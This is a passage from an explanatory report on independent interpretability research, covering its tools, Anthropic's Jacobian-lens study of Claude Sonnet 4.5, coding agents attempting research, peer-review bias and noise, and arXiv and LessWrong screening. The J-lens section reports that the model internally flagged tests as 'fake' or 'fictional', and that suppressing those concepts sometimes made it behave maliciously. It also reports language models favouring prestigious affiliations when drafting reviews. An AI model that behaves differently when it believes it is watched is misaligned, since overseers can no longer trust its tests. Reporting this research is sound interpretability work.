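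TransformerLens is the oldest of the main tools. It loads an open model, records the activations the researcher asks for, and lets the researcher change them during a run. Without it, someone who wants to patch activations has to find the right place in each model's code. Nanda writes in the TransformerLens documentation that he built it after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team and trying independent research. He had found good software for running and training models but very little for looking inside them. He borrowed much of the design from Garcon, a tool Anthropic used internally.

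By 2025 more than 500 public code repositories relied on TransformerLens, according to a comment on Meyer's funding request. Nanda, who had suggested that Meyer apply, paid for the two months himself. Nanda disclosed that he had created the library and that several of his projects would benefit. Meyer later said he had enough money to develop it full-time until the end of the year.

Meyer then had to step back, and Jonah Larson, a software engineer who had worked with him elsewhere, took over in February 2026. Larson announced a new design that April in *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026). Earlier versions had rebuilt every model inside the library, so each new type of model took a lot of work and any mistake in the rebuilding could cause a bug. The new version leaves the model's original code unchanged and adds a small adapter that TransformerLens uses to find each part. It supports about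 9,000 models, up from roughly 200. But at its release, Larson had not worked out how the new system should split a model across several GPUs, which a 70-billion-parameter model requires.

SAE Lens does a similar job for sparse autoencoders. Bloom wrote the training code for his own research, building on other open-source libraries, and Manifund counts its release among the results of a grant he received there. David Chanin, who audited SAEBench, now maintains SAE Lens with volunteers' help. In a comment on Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research Projects*, Nanda explained that he had asked Chanin to apply for money and had funded the request in full. At the time, Decode Research, the small group behind SAE Lens and the website Neuronpedia, had just lost the team member with the strongest research background.

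Neuronpedia lets anyone look up an SAE's dictionary items in a web browser. Each item's page shows texts that activate it and a suggested description, and visitors can strengthen the item to see how the model's answers change. Johnny Lin started the site in 2023 as a reference work on GPT-2 Small's neurons, then turned it into a game in which players described the neurons. Lin (2025) reports in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that players submitted more than 10,000 descriptions and that half scored higher than GPT-4's. He dropped the game in early 2024, on Bloom's advice, to concentrate on tools for researchers. By March 2025 the public data took up more than 4 TB and included over 50 million descriptions.

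Making those pages takes a lot of computing. In Manifund's *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*, Lin's team asked for money to produce 40 million of them for one set of SAEs, and planned to spend all of it on computing. Lin also thanks OpenAI's Superalignment team and several funds, including the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Decode is not a registered charity. According to Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025), its fiscal sponsor is Ashgro, which receives donations for Decode and passes them on.

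The 40 million pages were for Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained and gave away. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) covered every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 and some layers of the 27-billion one. They wrote in *Gemma Scope* that the high cost of training such a collection was holding back research outside industry. If an SAE for Gemma-2-2B takes 12 hours to train, as it did for Korznikov and colleagues, training one for each of the 26 layers would cost $936 at Bloom's price. The full collection would cost more because it also includes SAEs for the parts within each layer and for the larger models, which are more expensive to train. Lieberum, Nanda and Arthur Conmy, who all co-wrote the paper, had earlier published as independents.

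Google has since released Gemma Scope 2, whose SAEs cover Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). A researcher who downloads these SAEs doesn't have to pay to train them but still has to run baselines and controls.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers run experiments on models too big for their own machines. The researcher writes an experiment with a companion library, NNsight, and sends it to a server that already has the model in memory. The server runs the experiment and returns only the activations or answers the researcher asked for. Someone with a laptop can therefore patch a 70-billion-parameter model without renting the GPUs to hold it, provided NDIF hosts that model. The US National Science Foundation supports both projects with a research award, according to *NNsight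 and NDIF* (2024).

Apart from NDIF, this infrastructure depends heavily on a few people. Nanda created TransformerLens, paid for work on it and on SAE Lens, co-wrote *Gemma Scope* and encouraged Decode to apply for the dashboard money. Independent researchers can use the tools for free but have little control over whether anyone maintains them.

### Models that stay closed

None of these tools works on a closed model, so outsiders cannot study Claude's internals as Anthropic can. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for concepts that the model was ready to put into words but had not written.

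Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, is a descendant of nostalgebraist's logit lens. For each layer, the researchers measured how a tiny change in the activations, h, would affect the final layer's activations, both at that word and at later ones. They averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix:

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h

They then multiplied a layer's activations by J and decoded the result as the logit lens does:

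JLens(h) = LogitLens(Jh)

If J leaves h unchanged, this is the logit lens. Nanda argues that the J-lens comes closer than the tuned lens to reading what is already in a layer, because the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final predictions and can pick up ideas the model has not yet computed at that layer.

The researchers also replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French" in the model's activations while it processed a Spanish passage. The model then identified the passage as French, but still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue it. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache describe this experiment in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of responses that Anthropic invited.

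Some of the findings bear directly on safety. During tests of the model's behaviour, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" that the model had not written. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed these concepts, the model sometimes behaved maliciously in ways it had not before. Nanda was more cautious about this second result because suppressing a concept also makes the model less likely to write the word, which alone could change what it does next.

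An outside researcher could not repeat any of these experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, even with free API credits, because the J-lens needs the model's activations and gradients, and credits buy only the text it produces. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program and Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program have both offered such credits, which can pay for a coding agent or for thousands of test questions.

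Outsiders can try the method on open models instead. Nanda and two MATS scholars, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, tested it on Qwen 3.6 27B, whose weights need about 54 GB. They used only 25 prompts, since Anthropic had found that ten worked almost as well as 1,000. Nanda writes in his commentary that they reproduced the core claims. Swapping concepts had a weak effect on the model's reports. Tests involving several languages and misspelled words also worked.

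Other parts did not hold up as well. On two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country that makes champagne, the team could change the answer by swapping the intermediate idea, "France". But swapping the final answer always worked better, perhaps because the questions were too easy. Tests on poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda thought his team might have made mistakes or that Qwen might be less capable than Claude. Only someone with access to Claude's weights could rerun the original tests to help find out which.

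The team had a head start because Anthropic had sent Nanda a draft before publication, but others caught up quickly. Anthropic released its code for free reuse, and *jspace lenses* used it to prepare lenses for five open models. Neuronpedia added the J-lens for twelve models within days, and *Welcome to the J-Space* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) offered ready-made lenses for 36, the largest a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

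One person can afford a short experiment on even a very large open model. Nanda's team tried the lens on a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, whose weights take up 794 GB. Four prompts took about an hour on eight H200s, Nvidia cards with 141 GB each. Eight GPU hours would cost $24 to $64 at the prices used earlier, although a card like this may well cost more. The team did not check that lens very carefully. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* presents a lens for an even larger open model, with about 950 billion parameters. The model's weights would take up 475 GB even at half a byte each.

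### Coding agents as engineering help

A company or university may also provide engineers, or at least colleagues who can fix a broken program. Coding agents can now do much of this work. Nanda said that an agent given the J-lens paper reproduced the method "pretty well", but still advised people to read some of the results themselves. Larson is building a tool that uses Claude to draft the adapters that connect new models to TransformerLens.

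Kirgis and colleagues tested how much of a whole research project agents could do. They took the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. Two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 each had six days to write a paper on one question, using the API credit, GPU time and full internet access. The original authors then reviewed the results.

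The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty GPU set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. Before the test, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. People still had to repair a bug in the software that ran the agents, and they asked for both papers to be rewritten more clearly.

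The authors rejected both papers, scoring the personas paper 2 and the other 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals that might have answered its question, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. Both agents relied on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up.

More feedback did not help. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but mixed them in with minor complaints. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims when they needed a different approach. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit.

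The study was small, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on the same questions and may have preferred their own methods. But the agents never recommended acceptance when reviewing their own work either, and another agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol with different software, failed in much the same ways on one of the questions. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

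The agents worked without a researcher to guide them, so the study does not measure how much they help a person who uses them every day. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a forum post, describes one project done with AI help. Its author, a self-described beginner who is not a software developer, had an Intel Mac and used AI to write all the code. The project compared the J-lens with the logit lens on GPT-2 models of 124 million and 355 million parameters. The logit lens predicted the model's next word better at every layer of the smaller model and at all but one layer of the larger.

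The post includes some careful checks. With J set to make no change, the program gave exactly the same output as the logit lens, as it should. When the author kept only the largest 1 per cent of J's values, the J-lens seemed to do better at seven of eleven layers. The author then looked at the predicted words, found mostly commas and other filler, and threw out the result.

The comparison still provides little evidence about Anthropic's claims. GPT-2 suits the logit lens unusually well, as the author acknowledges, and predicting the next word is a poor test of a method for finding ideas the model has not written. The J-lens also did worse at predicting words slightly further ahead, which is a fairer test, but that result also comes only from GPT-2. AI could write the program on an old computer at little cost. An experienced colleague might have suggested a different model and a better test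 before the work began.

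## Whether peer reviewers mark down unknown authors

A researcher without experienced colleagues can still get expert criticism by submitting a paper to a conference. NeurIPS, ICML and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) all use double-blind review, so reviewers are not supposed to know whether the author has an employer. In single-blind review, which many journals and some conferences use, reviewers see the authors' names but stay anonymous themselves. Comparing the two systems shows how much an author's name affects reviewers' judgments.

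### The same paper under different names

The conference on Web Search and Data Mining (WSDM) used single-blind and double-blind review at the same time in 2017. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) explain in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* that the organisers split 242 reviewers at random into two equal groups and showed authors' names and affiliations to only one group. The organisers assigned each of 500 papers to two reviewers from each group.

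The blind reviewers' scores and rankings gave a measure of each paper's quality, q. Tomkins and colleagues then estimated the odds that a reviewer who saw the names would favour accepting the paper:

odds = e^(−1.83 + 0.80q + 0.49F + 0.46U + 0.74C + …)

F is 1 if the paper had a famous author, meaning someone with at least three earlier WSDM papers and 100 publications in total. U is 1 if it had an author at one of the top 50 universities for computer science, and C is 1 if it had an author at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. Each is 0 otherwise. The remaining terms, such as the authors' gender and country, had no significant effect.

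By this formula, a paper of average quality with none of these advantages had a 14 per cent chance of a favourable score from a reviewer who saw the names. The chance rose to 20 per cent if an author was at a top university, 21 per cent if an author was famous and 25 per cent if an author was at a top company. Reviewers who saw the names and those who didn't gave similar scores on average, so seeing the names mainly changed which papers reviewers liked.

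Some of this apparent bias may come from the statistics. Two blind reviewers can measure a paper's quality only roughly. If famous authors do write better papers, their fame will predict some of the quality that the blind scores missed, and the formula will count this as favouritism. *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) examines this problem and others in the WSDM design. Reviewers also bid for papers, and those who saw the names bid for 22 per cent fewer and were more likely to choose papers from top institutions. The experiment stopped before the reviewers discussed the papers, so it does not show how many acceptances the names would have changed.

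In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) sent every reviewer the same manuscript, so they did not have to measure its quality. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, wrote it with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. A finance journal invited about 3,300 researchers to review it. In the main comparison, the invitation named no author, and the manuscript showed Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. The manuscript was not online, so reviewers could not look it up.

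| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |

Showing Inoua's name raised the paper's rejection rate by 17 percentage points compared with showing no name, and showing Smith's lowered it by 26. Reviewers who saw Inoua's name also thought the paper's information was less new and its conclusions less well supported, although all the reviewers read the same text.

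The unknown author's disadvantage was less robust than the laureate's advantage. In another version of the experiment, the invitation to review also named the author. Reviewers who agreed to review the paper knowing it was Inoua's were more lenient, and the difference from anonymous review was no longer statistically significant, but Smith's advantage remained. The experiment also used only one finance paper and an extreme contrast in fame, so the exact percentages probably do not apply to a machine learning conference.

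An older study by Peters and Ceci, which Tomkins and colleagues describe, came closer to testing how reviewers treat papers from an unknown institution. With the original authors' permission, they resubmitted twelve published papers to the journals that had printed them, under invented names and affiliations such as the "Northern Plains Center for Research". Editors or reviewers recognised three. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious methodological flaws. But Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any papers under famous names for comparison, and a second set of reviewers might have rejected many of the twelve papers whatever names were on them.

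### What changed when ICLR hid the names

ICLR switched from single-blind to double-blind review in 2018 and publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers. In *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?*, Sun, Barry Danfa and Teplitskiy (2021) studied the change using 5,027 submissions. They ranked each year's papers by how often other researchers had cited the authors' earlier work, divided them into thirds, and compared the 2017 and 2018 scores.

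Once authors' names were hidden, scores for the most-cited third of authors fell significantly. Scores for the other two thirds did not change significantly, and neither did acceptance rates in any group. Many papers by well-known authors were good enough to be accepted without the higher scores their names had brought. As a check, Sun and colleagues compared 2018 with 2019, two years in which names were hidden, and found no significant change in scores.

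This was not a randomised experiment, and the groups were small enough that a modest gain for unknown authors could have gone unnoticed. Still, the results suggest that fame helped authors more than obscurity hurt them, as in the finance experiment. Hiding the names may also have improved decisions. Papers rejected in 2018 received fewer citations than those rejected in 2017, possibly because blind reviewers rejected fewer good papers. Another possible explanation, which Sun and colleagues also offer, is that blind reviewers may be harder on novel work, which tends to collect citations slowly.

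Newcomers to a conference may gain more from blinding. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared 71 computer science conferences and found that newcomers had a smaller share of the papers at conferences where reviewers could see authors' names. The conferences differ in many other ways, though, and some of the newcomers were experienced researchers from elsewhere in the field. Authors seem to think that blinding helps. According to *Association between author metadata and acceptance* (2022), an analysis of 128,454 articles at Nature-branded journals found that authors from less prestigious institutions were more likely to choose double-blind review.

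### How reviewers find out anyway

Most of these authors could post their paper online before the reviews were in, which NeurIPS and ICML both allow. A reviewer who types the title into a search engine will then find the names. In *To ArXiv or not to ArXiv*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) asked reviewers anonymously whether they had deliberately searched for a paper assigned to them. At ICML 2021, 269 of 753 respondents (36 per cent) said yes, as did 41 of 97 (42 per cent) at EC 2021, a smaller conference on economics and computation. Only 16 per cent of ICML's reviewers answered, and those who had searched may have been less willing to admit it, so the true figure could be higher.

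Reviewers sometimes know the authors without searching. Rastogi and colleagues cite an earlier survey of three double-blind conferences, in which 70 to 86 per cent of reviews contained no guess about who had written the paper. When reviewers did guess, they named at least one author correctly 72 to 85 per cent of the time. *Prestige over merit* (2025) reports that reviewers often recognise senior and well-established authors. Somebody with no earlier papers is much harder to identify from the text, so an unknown author mostly loses anonymity by posting a preprint.

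An author who takes that risk gains readers, but perhaps not many. Rastogi and colleagues also asked ICML reviewers whether they had already seen particular preprints outside the review process. They had in 11 per cent of cases when an author came from one of the ten top-ranked institutions, and in 7 per cent of cases otherwise.

*Bias at the Borderline* (2026), a study of 31,711 ICLR submissions from 2019 to 2025, provides the clearest evidence that leaks affect decisions. About a third of the submissions were borderline, so the area chair, who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision, had discretion. Among borderline papers with the same reviewer scores, ICLR accepted those without an author from a top-25 institution 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often. Nearly all of this gap came from papers whose authors could be identified from an early preprint, among which it was 3.4 points.

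A gap of 1.6 points is about one borderline paper in 60, and 3.4 points is about one in 30. Bias could explain these gaps, but so could area chairs noticing real strengths that the scores missed, or differences between authors who post early and those who wait. Rastogi and colleagues found the opposite of the ICLR pattern at ICML, where the correlation between an institution's rank and acceptance was slightly weaker for papers already online (0.11) than for the rest (0.16). This is a cruder test because they did not compare papers with equal scores, but it is a reason not to put too much weight on the ICLR result.

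Sun and colleagues found that when ICLR began hiding authors' names, the share of papers first posted online after the decision rose from 12 per cent in 2017 to 55 per cent in 2018. For an unaffiliated author, waiting to post means several months without the kind of comments from strangers that helped nostalgebraist correct the logit lens post. A compromise is to post early but submit the paper with a different title and a reworded abstract, which makes the preprint harder to find. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that conferences could require these changes to the title and abstract.

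Some reviewers use language models to draft reviews, which can also reintroduce the influence of prestige. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) gives examples from tests in which the model was given the authors' affiliations. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite frequently listed a lower-ranked affiliation as a possible concern but never mentioned a higher-ranked one. QwQ-32B, an open model, sometimes praised a strong affiliation and gave the paper a higher rating, though in a few cases it favoured the weaker one. Both models are now old. A model that reads only an anonymous PDF can't see the affiliations, though one that can search the web might find the preprint.

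### Prestige and the label "independent researcher"

None of these experiments tested how reviewers respond to seeing "independent researcher" under a paper's title. Smith and Inoua shared an affiliation, Chapman University, so their experiment tested only the effect of fame. Sun and colleagues measured citations. The comparison group in *Bias at the Borderline* is everyone outside 25 institutions, including professors at good universities. The claim that reviewers mark down unaffiliated authors is therefore inferred from the effects of prestige in general.

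The WSDM data included some unaffiliated authors, but Tomkins and colleagues grouped them with people at companies, government bodies and non-profits. Papers with mostly academic authors did no better than the rest when reviewers saw the names (odds 1.07 times as high, a difference well within chance). This result is weak evidence about unaffiliated authors, because their group also included people at Google and Microsoft.

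A randomised trial of 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review* in the late 1980s goes against the inference. Rebecca Blank found that authors outside academia did better when reviewers could see who they were. Many of them probably worked at respected places such as central banks, which would again make them a poor guide to someone working at home. The label "independent researcher" may also mean something different in interpretability, where Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy have both used it on well-known papers. It would be easy to test the label's effect directly by sending reviewers one manuscript under the same unknown name and varying only whether the affiliation is a mid-ranked university or "independent researcher".

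Counting the unaffiliated authors at a venue such as the NeurIPS 2025 workshop on mechanistic interpretability would show that such people get in, as the papers from Conmy, Karvonen and others already do, but not whether they get in less often than they should. To show that, the count would have to include rejected papers, whose authors many venues never name. It would also need a rule for classifying independents with institutional support, such as Conmy, and fellowship scholars, who may give the programme as their affiliation.

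### How much depends on which reviewers you get

Even when reviewers don't know who wrote a paper, its acceptance depends partly on chance. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS sent 166 papers to two separate committees, which disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them (26 per cent). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of a larger repeat in 2021. The organisers duplicated a random tenth of submissions and gave each copy its own reviewers and area chair, who did not know that the other copy existed. Of the 882 papers, 99 were accepted by both committees and 203 were accepted by only one. Neither committee accepted the other 580, including 118 that were withdrawn by their authors after the first reviews.

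The committees disagreed on 23 per cent of papers. If they had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35 per cent, so they did better than chance, but not by a wide margin. About half the papers that one committee accepted (50.6 per cent) were rejected by the other.

These counts give a rough idea of the prospects for someone who can afford one submission a year. Treating a withdrawal as a rejection:

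chance of acceptance at one attempt = 401 / 1,764 = 22.7%

chance that a second committee accepts after the first rejects = 203 / 1,363 = 14.9%

chance that at least one of two committees accepts = 302 / 882 = 34.2%

So an author with a typical submission has about a one in four chance of acceptance in the first year and, if neither the paper nor the competition changes, about a one in three chance by the end of the second. Rastogi and colleagues estimate that a suitable deadline comes roughly every three months, so an author who can resubmit at the next one doesn't have to wait a year for the second attempt. In practice authors improve their papers between attempts, so their chance on the second should be better than 14.9 per cent.

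Randomness in review decisions hurts an author with one good paper more than a large group. A paper that one NeurIPS committee accepted in 2021 had a 49.4 per cent chance of being accepted by another. At that rate, a laboratory that submits four such papers has a 93 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted (1 − 0.506⁴). If a funder wants to see a conference paper before renewing a grant, the decision on a single paper may determine whether an independent author's research continues.

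The long wait for a decision makes this worse. In 2021, NeurIPS took four months, from 28 May to 28 September. A researcher with six months of funding would have had to finish the paper in two months to get a decision before the money ran out. Authors also tend to overestimate their chances of acceptance. In a survey that year, the median NeurIPS author put them at about 70 per cent, nearly three times the actual rate.

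When Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews of papers the two committees had disagreed on, 48 per cent of the answers were that the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. In other cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. Acceptance therefore doesn't prove that a paper is free of serious errors, whoever wrote it.

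Running the experiment may have slightly distorted the figures. Some authors put more effort into answering whichever set of reviews was more favourable, and committees accepted duplicated papers slightly less often than other papers (22.7 against 25.8 per cent).

More recent estimates are similar. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used the public scores of 36,113 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025 to estimate how much reviewers of the same paper differ, then simulated two committees for each paper. The simulated committees disagreed on 20 to 25 per cent of papers, with no clear trend over the nine years. Huang, an independent researcher, also reported a test of the method against the NeurIPS 2021 experiment. With four reviewers per paper, it predicted 21.9 per cent disagreement among papers that reached a decision, but the actual figure was 26.6 per cent, so the ICLR estimates may be too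 low.

At conferences that hide names, this noise matters far more to an unknown author than the measured effect of prestige. Changing the committee would replace about half of the accepted papers, while the affiliation gap at ICLR is at most a few borderline papers in every hundred. A single rejection is therefore weak evidence about an author's ability or about bias. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), by Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the experiment, traces what happened to 680 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014. More than a third of the rejected papers eventually appeared in other high-quality venues, according to Beygelzimer and colleagues.

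## How archives, conferences and forums screen unknown authors

A paper rejected by a conference can still reach readers online. Most machine learning researchers put their papers on arXiv, a free archive of preprints (papers shared before peer review), and many people in AI safety publish on the forum LessWrong. Both sites screen newcomers and have become stricter since 2025 because people were submitting so much text written by language models.

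Suppose a researcher has compared two kinds of sparse autoencoder and written up the result. The researcher has a personal email address, no employer and no earlier papers.

### Getting a paper onto arXiv

A first-time author on arXiv needs an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field. Until January 2026, newcomers with an email address from a recognised university or research institution could skip this step. Jones (2026) reports that an institutional address has not been enough since 21 January. Authors who have already posted in the same section are exempt.

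An unaffiliated newcomer needed an endorser before the rule changed in January and still needs one, but now has to compete for endorsers' attention with newcomers from universities, who used to be exempt. An institutional address is still useful. According to arXiv's *Math Endorsement* page, people submitting maths papers are endorsed automatically if they have both an institutional address and an earlier arXiv paper submitted by a co-author. A co-author of that paper who has only a personal address must find an endorser.

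To get an arXiv endorsement, a researcher starts a submission, and arXiv sends them an email to forward to a possible endorser. To find one, the researcher looks up the papers that the new work cites, where a link at the bottom of each abstract page shows which of the paper's authors can endorse. One endorsement is enough for a category, but arXiv considers it inappropriate to email large numbers of people or to keep asking the same person.

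arXiv endorsers must have posted a certain number of papers in the field between three months and five years earlier. arXiv asks them to know the author or look at the paper, and to refuse if the author seems unfamiliar with the basic facts of the field. It doesn't expect them to read the paper closely or check its correctness, so an endorsement is almost no evidence that the results are right.

Having a paper accepted elsewhere doesn't exempt an author from arXiv's endorsement requirement. One author with two papers accepted for a programme at AAAI, a large AI conference, still had to ask strangers on a public forum for an endorsement. Another independent researcher complained to arXiv that the rule puts some groups at a disadvantage, proposed a provisional route for people without an endorser, and asked for an accommodation because of a disability. According to that researcher's *Open Letter*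 (2026), which gives only one side of the dispute, arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions". The letter is on Zenodo, a general repository that does not require endorsement. Papers there get a permanent link, but far fewer machine learning researchers browse Zenodo than arXiv.

An independent researcher with an endorsement can submit a paper to arXiv, where volunteer moderators decide whether to accept it. They don't give feedback, so a rejected author may not learn what was wrong. Established academics get rejected too. When arXiv told Ulrike Hahn, a psychology professor, that her submission lacked "sufficient original or substantive scholarly research", she objected to the reason it gave. Hahn (2026) points out in *Is AI killing scientific reform?* that some reformers want authors to publish first and let the field judge the work afterwards. An archive that judges the work in advance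 prevents this.

Since October 2025, arXiv's computer science section has taken review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them (*Attention Authors*, 2025). Workshop review is generally not enough. According to the technology news site 404 Media, arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them little more than annotated bibliographies. arXiv described the change as stricter enforcement of existing rules. It had never officially welcomed such papers but had accepted some that were of academic interest, often from researchers it knew.

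This affects independent researchers because a literature review needs no GPU, which makes it a cheap first project. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the review by nearly thirty researchers, went onto arXiv in January 2025, before the change. A similar paper would now have to pass peer review before arXiv would accept it. Our researcher's comparison of autoencoders is new experimental work, so the restriction does not apply to it.

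In 2026 arXiv said it would suspend authors for a year over "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that this includes citations to papers that don't exist and notes left by the model, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. After the suspension, arXiv may accept only peer-reviewed work from the author, typically until they have submitted three such papers. An independent researcher who submits one conference paper a year could take several years to regain normal submission rights.

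arXiv uses a detection algorithm and takes complaints from readers, but it is unclear how often it will catch offenders. Anna Abalkina, who studies research fraud, welcomed the ban but said there were many rules and not many ways to enforce them, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*.

Finally, since 1 October 2026 nobody has been able to submit more than two papers in a calendar month, a limit that will hardly affect someone who spends six months on a project. Rejected papers count towards the limit because they also use up moderators' time, according to The Insider (2026), a Russian news outlet. A paper with several authors counts only against the person who uploads it, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round the limit by taking turns to upload.

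### Why arXiv tightened its rules

Monthly submissions to arXiv rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled to 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv's announcement of the limit. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets. The Insider reports that submissions to the artificial intelligence category had grown more than sixfold in two years.

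Some of this growth is real research. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science committee, told Brainard (2026), a reporter at *Science*, that it partly reflects a surge in papers about AI. But arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, has seen its rejection rate climb sharply since 2023, after ChatGPT came into wide use. He told Singh (2025), a researcher at the institute Data & Society, that the surge came mainly from new submitters.

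Ginsparg became alarmed on a hike, when his son asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes, the chatbot wrote a complete paper with an abstract, figures and references, and explained how to submit it to arXiv. It also recommended registering with an institutional email address, which was already a poor check because alumni and hospital staff can have one. Singh's article suggested requiring all first-time authors to have a human endorser, and arXiv made that change less than three months later.

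Language models also undermined the moderators' usual method. Ginsparg describes arXiv's screening as closer to "career review" than to peer review. Moderators used to skim ten to fifteen abstracts a day, and an experienced one could tell from a glance at an abstract whether its author knew the field. A machine-written paper can have a reasonable abstract and fluent paragraphs but skip steps in its argument, and a moderator finds the gaps only by following the argument. arXiv doesn't have the staff to read papers that closely. Brainard reports that it had 27 employees, annual costs of $6.7 million and an expected 300,000 new preprints in 2026, or about $22 per preprint.

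Endorsement is aimed at newcomers. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said it was meant "mostly to try and discourage very junior, unskilled people", in an article reposted by Library Learning Space (2026). The monthly limit is aimed at what Dietterich calls a relatively small share of authors who submit many poor papers. An independent researcher with one careful paper belongs to neither group, but moderators see an unfamiliar name without an institution and may mistake the researcher for an unskilled newcomer.

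It is too early to say whether the limit works. arXiv received 42,000 papers in October 2026, the limit's first month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The daily rate was about 1,350, almost the same as in September, which is a day shorter.

Other archives have had similar trouble. engrXiv, which hosts engineering preprints, declined roughly half of its 2025 submissions after an influx of papers that sounded technical but made little sense (engrXiv, 2025). A social science archive has stopped taking technical AI research for now. An author rejected by arXiv therefore has fewer widely read alternatives than a few years ago.

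### Accounts and reviewing duties at conferences

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR take submissions through OpenReview, a website that also manages their reviews, and every author needs a profile there. OpenReview activates a profile automatically if the person signs up with an institutional email address. Otherwise, a moderator has to check the profile, and conferences warn that this can take up to two weeks. The check is a mild obstacle, but a researcher who signs up just before the submission deadline may miss it.

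Conferences also need far more reviewers than they used to, so several now require authors to help. ICML, for instance, has asked that one author of each submission review other papers, unless its authors lack the experience. An author who takes on the job and neglects it can have their own paper rejected. A researcher with no earlier papers would probably be exempt. After one or two publications the exemption ends, and someone who works alone has no co-author to share the unpaid reviewing with. But reviewing is also one of the few ways to see how experts judge unpublished work without a colleague or mentor to ask.

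### First posts on LessWrong

A forum is the quickest of these routes. Anyone can open a LessWrong account, but moderators review a new user's first post or comment before it appears. They publish a list of the posts they reject, usually with a short reason; arXiv's moderators disclose less. The Alignment Forum, a sister site for technical work on AI safety, is harder to get into. Only members can post there directly, but a member or moderator can promote a LessWrong post to it.

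LessWrong's March 2025 policy on machine-written text lets authors use a language model for research or drafting, but they must add significant value of their own, check everything and vouch for the result. The moderators suggested spending at least a minute checking and editing every 50 words, or at least an hour for a 3,000-word post. Raymond Arnold, one of the moderators, wrote that year that ten to twenty new users a day were posting about an emergent or recursive process they believed they had discovered while talking to a chatbot.

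Many such people are sincere. Ginsparg mentioned a man who spent three weeks convinced that he had found a new branch of mathematics, after a chatbot kept encouraging him. The LessWrong user eggsyntax wrote "Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real" (2025) for people in this position. The post recommends asking a different model for a critical assessment, in a new conversation with no memory of the earlier ones. If the idea survives, the post advises stating a falsifiable hypothesis and working out what evidence would disprove it.

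The first check takes little effort and probably catches many hopeless ideas, because a model in a new conversation has not already praised the idea. It is less useful for a competent paper with a subtle fault, and comments from AI reviewers did little to improve the papers written by Kirgis and colleagues' research agents. The second check is better because it depends on an experiment rather than on anyone's opinion of the write-up.

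### How a forum post is judged

Conferences usually require three or more reviewers to read a paper and give reasons for their scores, but nobody has to read a forum post. Readers vote a post up or down, and votes count for more when they come from users with more karma, the site's measure of past approval. A high score means that established users liked the post. They may have liked it for its question or clear writing, and few of them will have run the code.

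Comments are more informative, and they can lead to corrections, as they did for nostalgebraist's post on the logit lens. But a post by an unknown author may get no comments, unlike a rejected conference paper, which at least gets reviews. The lack of comments could mean that readers found no mistakes, or that nobody with the right knowledge opened the post.

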